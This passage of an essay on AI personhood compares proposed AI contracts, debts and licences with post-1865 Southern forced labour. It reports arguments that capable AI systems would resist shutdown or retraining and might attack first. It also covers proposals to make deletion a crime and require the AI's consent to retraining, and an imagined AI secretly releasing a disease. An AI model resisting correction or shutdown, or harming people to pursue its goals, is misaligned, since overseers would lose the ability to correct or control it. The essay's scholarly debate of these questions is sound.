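Ehrett, who also opposes AI personhood, predicts that it would increase developers' political power, damage human relationships and harden attitudes towards people with disabilities. Alexander and Caviola, who oppose the bans, acknowledge some of the danger, since a company could make huge numbers of copies of an AI system and might control elections if each copy could vote. They would rather ban AI voting or marriage than rule out every kind of legal status. They also object that legislators cannot settle by statute whether an AI system could be conscious.

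Kalantry opposes AI personhood, but she finds the reasoning of Idaho and Utah legislators inconsistent. They told her, or said in debate, that only human beings are persons, yet both states' laws still recognise corporations as persons.

State bans on AI personhood have had little effect so far, because AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly stop state judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. They could not bind a federal court interpreting the Thirteenth Amendment. But most contract and property law is state law, so a ban could block the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. According to Alexander and Caviola, the bans do not address whether a non-person may run a corporation, so AI systems might be able to run a company that has the rights they lack.

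### Contract, property and the right to sue

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems rights mainly to protect humans. They are concerned with systems that would be at least as capable as people, pursue long-term plans and not fully share human goals. A developer would want to shut down or retrain such a system, and the system would have reason to resist, so each side might do best by striking first. The invented payoffs below show the problem, with the humans' result first in each pair.

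| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other side does, each gets one point more by attacking. Both therefore attack and get 1, although they could have had 3.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be shut down would not solve this, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more powerful, and because it would help the AI only at humans' expense. A contract can benefit both sides. For example, an AI system might supply a cure for a deadly cancer in exchange for computing power to use for its own purposes, but no court would enforce that bargain today. The AI would also need property rights, to keep what it earned, and the right to sue people who harmed it. These are close to the rights that Congress gave freed people in the Civil Rights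 Act of 1866.

If years of trade were worth another 5 points to each side, peace would be worth 8 and attacking a peaceful partner would still be worth 4. Neither side would then want to attack first. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, because it would get 1 point instead of 0. In this example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and each side still has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen.

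One objection is that AI systems would use their wealth to gain power over people. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud or violence. A system that expects deletion anyway has little reason to fear punishment. Another objection is that humans would eventually have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer that even an AI that is better than humans at everything would gain by leaving less valuable work to people, because its time would be worth more elsewhere. This argument holds only while AI labour is scarce. If companies could cheaply run as many copies as they liked, an AI might have no reason to hire anyone.

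Salib and Goldstein also argue that giving AI systems rights would promote economic growth, because a worker that can keep some of its earnings has a reason to produce more. But a company may have little reason to spend billions of dollars building a system it could not own, so they suggest that developers might receive a share of the AI's earnings.

### Corporate personhood or legal identity

Alexander and colleagues think it matters greatly which kind of legal person an AI system would become. A corporation is a "fictional" person, which the law creates and can abolish. A human being is a "non-fictional" person, whom the law recognises but did not create. A human usually becomes registered as a person through a legal identity, which normally starts with a birth certificate and ends with a death certificate. Under international law, legal identity brings basic rights, including the right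 to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

An AI system with corporate-style personhood might hold a bank account and sign contracts while somebody else owned it, and the legislature could later take that status away. A system with legal identity would have a claim against being owned at all. Salib and Goldstein propose rights that corporations already have, so their plan could work with either status.

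Alexander and colleagues tentatively favour legal identity for some advanced future systems because they think it would keep the law more coherent. If AI systems remained objects, courts might have to deal with people who wanted to marry a companion robot, leave it money or set it free, none of which is possible with an object. But legislators could also keep the law coherent by forbidding marriages and bequests to machines, as several are trying to do. The argument is stronger if AI systems turn out to have interests, because a law that protected those interests while treating the systems as things would be hard to defend.

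### Proposals for the weights

In a November 2026 proposal, Sekatskaya argues that an AI system's main reason to seize power would be that humans can turn it off. She would therefore give two basic rights to any AI that qualified as an agent. Deleting it would be a crime, and it would own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. Nobody could take this property away, and the AI could not sell it, just as a person cannot sell the right to bodily integrity. Developers could not retrain the system without its consent. In return, it would pay taxes and be liable for harm it caused.

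Salib and Goldstein's objection to a bare right against shutdown applies here too, since a frightened legislature could repeal the law. Sekatskaya expects that there would be many AI systems and that they would help humans police any that broke the agreement, because the law would also protect them from one another. That depends on the systems not siding with each other. Making deletion a crime would remove the most obvious remedy if a system proved dangerous. Sekatskaya would extend rights gradually, as each side showed it could be trusted, but leaves open which systems would qualify and how to count copies. If a system made a thousand copies of itself and each had a right to its own computers, somebody would have to supply them.

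A less radical draft plan, which its author describes as unfinished, would treat the AI as an employee bound to accept correction. It could turn down work or quit at any time, but while it worked for a customer it would have to follow instructions, and if it disagreed it could only leave. The copy assigned to each customer would review its memories of earlier jobs before deciding whether to work for that customer, and it could charge more for rude or tedious customers.

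| | Today | Sekatskaya's proposal | The draft employment plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer holds them | The AI owns them | An oversight body holds them in trust, out of the AI's reach |
| Computers | The developer owns or rents them | The AI owns what it needs | Licensed companies provide them at audited prices, and the AI can switch |
| Retraining | The developer decides | Only with the AI's consent | Only through a controlled process, which the AI can partly reverse |
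| Deletion | The developer decides | A crime | Only after due process |
| Earnings | The developer keeps them | The AI keeps them, after tax | The AI keeps them, after payments to the developer, the host company and the oversight body |

The draft would let the developer recover only its audited costs plus a regulated return. Payments would stop when it had recovered that amount or when a fixed period ended, whichever came first. This rule is meant to avoid a problem with indentured labour, where a debt might never end if the creditor kept the accounts. An AI that earned too little would not be shut down, and the developer would bear the loss.

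Under this plan, the oversight body would hold the AI's weights, monitor what the AI sent over the internet and take a share of its income. The draft does not settle who would hold the body accountable or when an AI would be free of these controls. The author suggests five years, ten years or never.

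## Whether licences and contracts could restore ownership of AI persons

A legislature less friendly to AI systems than the draft plan's author could use licences, debts and hosting contracts to create something much closer to ownership. If a country recognised some AI systems as persons and banned anyone from owning them, their developers would still run the computers, might still hold the weights and would still want the systems' work, much as planters in January 1866 still held the land and wanted cotton picked.

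### From abolition to AI persons

Published authors supply only part of the argument that substitutes for ownership would follow.

1. Abolition ended owners' title to workers but not their demand for labour. The history of the South after 1865 shows this.
2. Lawmakers and employers then recovered several of an owner's powers through vagrancy laws, leases, debts and contracts. On Allain's reading of the 1926 definition, a court could call the result slavery even though nobody held title.
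3. An AI person would need weights and computing power to exist, and companies would control both unless the law intervened. Salib and Goldstein start from this control, and so does Sekatskaya.
4. Companies would have a reason to use that control to keep the AI working for them. This is an inference from what planters did.
5. A law that banned owning AI persons but ignored licences, debts and hosting could therefore leave companies with most of an owner's powers. This is also an inference.

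Alexander and colleagues ask whether indentured servitude would be legal for AI workers. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively claim that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent if it can give that consent.

One case of abolition cannot prove that substitutes for slave ownership always follow. Southern lawmakers also wanted to keep Black people subordinate, and companies have no obvious equivalent motive in dealing with AIs, although public fear of AI systems could win votes for harsh laws. Companies could take a similar route, but the argument gives no probability that they would.

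It also applies only to some kinds of recognition. Shareholders may own a corporation, so a developer whose AI had corporate-style personhood would need no substitute for ownership. Similarly, a Roman master could let a slave trade with a fund called a *peculium* while still owning him. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) recounts that some legal writers have proposed this as a model for AI, but he thinks long-discarded slave law is poor support for such a proposal.

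Roman masters made money by treating slaves as both tools and colleagues, although *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, quotes the philosopher Mary Midgley's remark that it is "not possible to treat something as both a tool and a colleague". The Roman practice caused legal problems because slaves could do business for their masters but, in early Roman law, nobody could sue the slaves. So giving an AI the power to sign contracts would not settle who controlled it.

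### Licences, hosts and sentences

If a licence for AI persons named an employer, it could work like the written proof of employment that Mississippi demanded every January. Governments may have good reason to license powerful systems, and Chesterman includes licensing among practical proposals for governing them. An AI that earned a licence by passing a safety test, and kept it when it changed jobs, would be in much the same position as an airline pilot. But if only a sponsoring company could apply, and the licence lapsed when the AI left that company, quitting would make the AI illegal. If the regulator could then assign unlicensed systems to whichever company paid their arrears, it would be doing what Mississippi's sheriffs did when they hired out vagrants.

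Stopping an AI from moving to another host would be harder to recognise as a restriction on labour, because trade-secret law might already prevent the move. If the developer kept a legal claim to the weights, it could sue any company that agreed to run the AI. Southern enticement laws similarly penalised the rival employer.

Developers would have a better excuse than planters did for stopping workers from leaving. A planter who lost a sharecropper lost one family's work, but a developer could lose its exclusive hold on a system that had been very expensive to train. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to stop individual copies of an AI from selling the valuable software they consist of, because otherwise few companies would pay to train new ones. A royalty would protect the investment with less control over the AI. The AI could move, and its new host would pay the developer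 a share of its income for a fixed number of years.

Any such law would also have to distinguish an AI's escape from its abduction. Bostrom and Shulman point out that pirating software could amount to kidnapping if the software were a mind. The copying is technically the same whether or not the AI wanted to leave, so a court would have to find out what the AI wanted.

A court might also sentence an AI person to work. An AI might win the Thirteenth Amendment's protection, which the orcas in *Tilikum* were denied, by showing that it could understand and obey such a sentence. But the amendment's exception for criminal punishment would then apply to it too. Lawmakers could make it an offence for an AI to run without a licence, as the Black Codes made it an offence to have no job.

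Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies of an AI might share responsibilities, much as a person today answers for what he did last year. If one conviction bound a thousand copies, a state could gain a thousand workers from a single offence. On Pope's narrow reading of the Thirteenth Amendment's punishment exception, the state could not lease them out for revenue, but courts have not adopted that reading.

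| Device | In the South | For an AI person | A version that gives less control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Written proof of a home or job every January | A licence that lapses when the AI leaves its sponsor | A licence that the AI holds and takes with it |
| Debt | The store account and the surety's contract | A bill for training and computing, with the developer keeping the accounts | Audited costs, a cap and an end date |
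| Bar on moving | Enticement laws | Lawsuits against any new host | A royalty that the new host pays for a fixed period |
| Punishment | Convict leasing | A sentence to work for a company | A fine or a suspension from which nobody profits |

### When the AI can never pay off its debt

The sharecropper's debt formula applies unchanged to an AI. In an invented example, an AI person accepts a debt of $100 million for its training, at 10 per cent interest. Every year it buys $40 million of computing power from its developer, which credits it with $55 million for its work.

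In the first year the AI has $15 million left after paying for computing. Interest takes $10 million of that, so the debt falls by $5 million to $95 million. Each year the interest shrinks a little, and the AI clears the debt in its twelfth year. The debt falls only when:

earnings credited − cost of computing > debt × interest rate

At the start, the right-hand side is $10 million. Small changes to the account can push the left-hand side below it.

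| Change to the account | Left after computing in year 1 | What happens to the debt |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15 million | The AI clears it in year 12 |
| The developer charges no interest | $15 million | The AI clears it in year 7 |
| The developer charges 15 per cent more for computing | $9 million | It grows every year |
| The developer credits 10 per cent less for the work | $9.5 million | It grows every year |
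| Competition from newer models cuts earnings by 5 per cent a year | $15 million | It falls to about $92 million after three years, then grows |
| Earnings and computing costs both fall by 5 per cent a year | $15 million | It falls by 5 per cent a year and never reaches zero |

A markup of $6 million a year means that the debt, which would otherwise be paid off in twelve years, is never paid off. If the developer is both the only seller of computing and the only buyer of the AI's work, it sets both prices, as many Southern landlords did, and can keep the AI in debt without falsifying anything.

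A cropper owed money for food and seed he had used, but the AI would owe money for its own creation, which it had no chance to refuse. Courts don't normally enforce a debt that the debtor never agreed to, so a developer would probably need the AI to sign for it after becoming a person, when it already depended on the developer for computing. The men on the Senator's plantation in Georgia were in a similar position when they acknowledged their debts.

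Copying would complicate an AI's debt. If a thousand copies shared the $100 million, each would owe $100,000, but if each owed the full sum, the developer could recover its costs a thousand times. Alexander and colleagues ask which copy of a model would hold its legal personhood, and the answer would also help decide who owed the money. Under the harshest rule, every new copy would start with its original's debt. That would go further than peonage in New Mexico, which children did not inherit, and would resemble hereditary slavery.

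A permanent debt would also protect the developer from people whom the AI harmed. An AI that never paid off its debt might own nothing. Someone who won a lawsuit against it could be paid only after the developer, unless the law also held the developer responsible.

The cap and end date in the draft employment plan would prevent endless debt. Under Sekatskaya's proposal, the AI would own the computing power it needed, so the developer could not overcharge for it. Bankruptcy, which already lets people escape debts they cannot pay, would be a more familiar remedy. But as with the sharecropper, whether the debt trapped the AI would depend on what happened when it left.

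### Testing an AI's contract against Bailey

Under *Bailey* and the cases that followed it, a creditor may sue a worker who quits in debt, but a state may not make quitting any part of a crime. If courts applied the same rule to AI persons, a creditor could sue an AI that quit in debt, but a state could not prosecute it for quitting.

A clause giving the developer 20 per cent of the AI's earnings for ten years, wherever it worked, would probably be lawful. The AI could change employers or stop working altogether, and the developer would have only a claim to money. A court might still think 20 per cent was too much.

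A clause that charged the AI $50 million for leaving within ten years would be much more suspect, especially if the developer had already recovered the cost of training. An AI with $2 million could avoid the charge only by staying. *Bailey* concerned criminal prosecution, so the ruling might not apply to a penalty that the developer could collect only through a lawsuit. In ordinary contract cases, though, judges often refuse to enforce a charge far above the likely loss. A statute that let the state prosecute the AI for leaving without paying would have the same fault as Alabama's law.

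A legislature could also copy Alabama's presumption of fraud. An AI uses computing power continuously and would probably pay for it at intervals, so it would almost always owe something when it left. If leaving with an unpaid bill counted as evidence of fraud, nearly every departure could be prosecuted as fraud. The AI's stored records might show what it had intended when it signed, whereas Bailey could not tell his jury what he had intended. But the developer would probably hold those records, as landlords held the account books.

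The most difficult case is a contract that says only that the developer will stop supplying computing power if the AI stops working for it. Businesses can usually choose their customers, and this clause would involve no sheriff, judge or fine, so *Bailey* might not apply. Yet the threat would be stronger than anything in Alabama's statute. Bailey faced months of hard labour, and a farm hand who quit could at least go to another farm, but an AI without computing power would stop running.

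If a host stopped running an AI, the seriousness of this would depend on what the host did with the weights. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026), who favour legal identity for some future systems, distinguish an off-switch, which suspends an AI but saves its weights and current state, from a kill-switch, which destroys them. On many theories of what makes an AI the same individual over time, it survives suspension. A host that saved everything and handed it to a competitor would be like a landlord who ends a lease. But a saved copy that nobody was allowed to run would be little use to the AI, so the right to move to another host matters as much as the saving.

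Withdrawing computing power also seems closer to the isolation Judge Wallace banned in Colorado's prisons than to the loss of privileges she allowed. The definition of involuntary servitude in *Kozminski* might still not cover it, but the trafficking law of 2000 would probably fit better because it covers threats of "serious harm", including nonphysical harm. If a court counted an AI as a person under that law, threatening to switch it off unless it worked could be a crime, even though switching it off for other reasons was not. Legislation could reduce the threat by requiring hosts to give notice and release the weights.

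### Interests, wishes and copies

Some critics think that controlling AI systems through licences and contracts would wrong nobody. Chesterman writes that machines "do not suffer; they simulate response". He opposes AI personhood for now but would reconsider if a system showed lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability. If future systems have no interests either, a company that controls one through debt does it no injustice.

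Salib and Goldstein's argument that trade would keep the peace, however, requires only that an AI pursue goals, not that it be able to suffer. An AI that could never clear its debts or change hosts would gain almost nothing from its rights and would have little reason to keep the peace. The practical argument against these contracts would therefore hold even if the moral one failed.

Developers could also train AI persons to want the work. Bostrom and Shulman think designing an AI's motives is not generally wrong, but they consider consent a weak safeguard when someone has engineered it. As one check, they suggest keeping earlier saved versions of a digital mind and letting those versions approve or veto later changes. An earlier version could then object to training that would remove its wish to leave. But the same developer would have trained that version, so the check works only if the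 developer did not shape it to approve.

An AI that really wanted the work would stay without a penalty for leaving. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues similarly that an AI that shared human goals could donate its income to people, so humanity would lose little by letting it own its labour. The developer might disagree if the AI gave the money to someone else. But a developer that trusted how it had trained the AI would have little need for an exit penalty.

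Copying AI systems is a more serious problem because it weakens the power to leave, which Justice Jackson relied on in *Pollock*. A planter who lost a sharecropper had to find another, which is partly why planters competed for workers. A developer could replace an AI that quit with a copy of one that had stayed. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if customers wanted unusually compliant AI, one such system could be copied into an enormous "exploited underclass".

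Like a convict lessee, the developer could replace a worker at almost no cost, perhaps within minutes. The right to quit would therefore protect the AI that used it but would not improve conditions for the remaining copies. Those copies would need other protection, such as limits on copying or minimum terms for all of them. Bostrom and Shulman argue that governments must regulate AI reproduction and may need to enforce rules such as minimum wages inside computers.

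### Whether the comparison is fair

Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, object to comparing robots with enslaved people. They argue that no one could enslave a robot, because being human means living in a body among other people. In their view, listing enslaved people and women alongside robots dehumanises the people without humanising the robots. They also criticise another philosopher for saying that "we" emancipated slaves and women, because this takes the viewpoint of those who had held the power. The history of forced labour after 1865 supports that criticism. Bailey's wife found his lawyer, Black activists gathered evidence and protested, and prisoners mutinied and escaped.

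Birhane and van Dijk also reject the opposite view, argued by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, that people should treat robots as slaves, meaning tools that serve humans. They reply that calling a robot a slave already treats it as human. They compare its owner with the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's experiments, who believed they were giving a man painful electric shocks. The man was an actor and received no shocks, but some of the volunteers were traumatised by what they thought they had done.

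Chesterman calls the comparison "powerful but perilous" and warns that it may trivialise what human emancipation achieved. *Tool or Colleague?* describes the same unease in Lawrence Solum, an early writer on AI personhood, who felt that refusing rights to an AI resembled a slaveholder's reasoning but ultimately rejected the comparison.

Comparing legal devices avoids part of this problem. A statute that ties a licence to an employer works the same way whoever the worker is, and saying so does not imply that an AI suffers as John Clarke did in the mine. But the devices matter to history because of what they did to people like him, and an argument that treats his sentence only as a design to avoid is open to Birhane and van Dijk's charge. They also think the robot-rights debate draws attention away from people whom AI systems harm now. Human workers can use the tests in *Bailey* and *Reynolds*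 today, whether or not machines are conscious.

In Pluralistic's *"Rights for robots" and the AI slavery fantasy* (2026), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow argues that companies sell AI by offering bosses a worker who deserves no consideration, in effect a slave. He thinks campaigning for robot rights supports this sales pitch, because it implies that the chatbots a boss has just bought are people without rights. The economist Yanis Varoufakis also warns, in UnHerd's *AI and the false consciousness trap* (2026), that ascribing human traits to chatbots empowers "techlords".

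Doctorow is probably right that talk of AI persons can make a product sound more impressive, but he offers no evidence about buyers' decisions. A law that let an AI quit and keep its earnings would also make it less attractive to a customer who wanted a slave. He also thinks corporate personhood gave companies power at people's expense, a warning that applies directly to an AI person in permanent debt. Its developer could keep it as a worker that was unable to leave and also blame it, as a separate legal person, when something went wrong. People who dislike AI rights therefore also have reason to oppose contracts that keep AI persons in debt.

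### Telling a safety rule from a pretext

Freed people posed no danger that justified the Black Codes, but an AI system might be dangerous. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari and others worry that AI rights would prevent people from shutting down a system that threatened them.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post compared giving AI systems property so that they need not deceive anyone to giving burglars money so that they need not break in. He argued that wherever the law sets its limits, an AI that wants something beyond them will look for ways around them. The post's author replied that most systems would do better by trading than by stealing, but accepted that this would not hold for a system whose goal was theft itself. The commenter answered that an AI, which cannot fall ill, might gain from secretly releasing a disease even with a 40 per cent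 chance of getting caught.

The commenter's examples call for detection and restraint, and neither requires the developer to keep the AI's earnings or stop it from changing employers, though he is right that rights alone would not make a dangerous system safe. Alexander and Simon argue that American law could require an off-switch even for an AI with a human being's basic rights, provided that officials periodically reviewed each suspension. They base this on quarantine and pre-trial detention, which restrict people who may be dangerous without proof of a crime. They add that shutting down a system that cooperates, even with legal paperwork, might be easier than shutting down one that resists. They take no position on whether anyone should build such systems.

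One way to tell a safety rule from a pretext is to ask who gains the restrained person's labour while the restriction lasts. Quarantine restrains a person to stop an infection from spreading, and nobody profits from his work, whereas a convict lease gave a mining company the prisoner's labour. The test is an inference from the Southern record, and it is close to Justice Day's practice in *Reynolds* of judging a law by its "operation and effect".

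| Rule for AI persons | Who gains the labour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator may suspend a dangerous AI, subject to review | Nobody, since the AI stops working | A safety rule |
| An AI may run only on computers that inspectors have approved, and any company may apply | Whichever approved host the AI chooses | Mostly a safety rule |
| An AI may run only on its developer's computers | The developer | Doubtful, unless no other host could meet the standard |
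| An AI that fails a safety test must work for its developer until it passes | The developer, for as long as the AI fails | Probably a pretext |

In the last case, the developer would have a reason to make the test hard to pass, just as Alabama's coal companies had a reason to delay the release of skilled prisoners. An AI too dangerous to work elsewhere may also be too dangerous to work for its developer, so a rule that allowed only the second would need a justification.

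The test can give the wrong answer when a restriction is both necessary and profitable. For example, a developer may be the only company that knows its system well enough to monitor it. A legislature could then keep the restriction but remove the profit, perhaps by paying the AI's earnings into a fund that the developer could not touch. If the developer then lost interest in the rule, that would suggest the rule had served its profits more than safety. Giving the money to the government would be less safe, since a state can also profit from forced labour, as Mississippi did at Parchman. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people may owe compensation to AI systems restricted for public safety, and could save copies of those systems to compensate them once the danger has passed.

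Chesterman doubts that licences or off-switches would control a system much more capable than its overseers. If he is right, debts and hosting contracts would not control it either. They would bind only less capable systems, and the safety argument for binding those is weakest.
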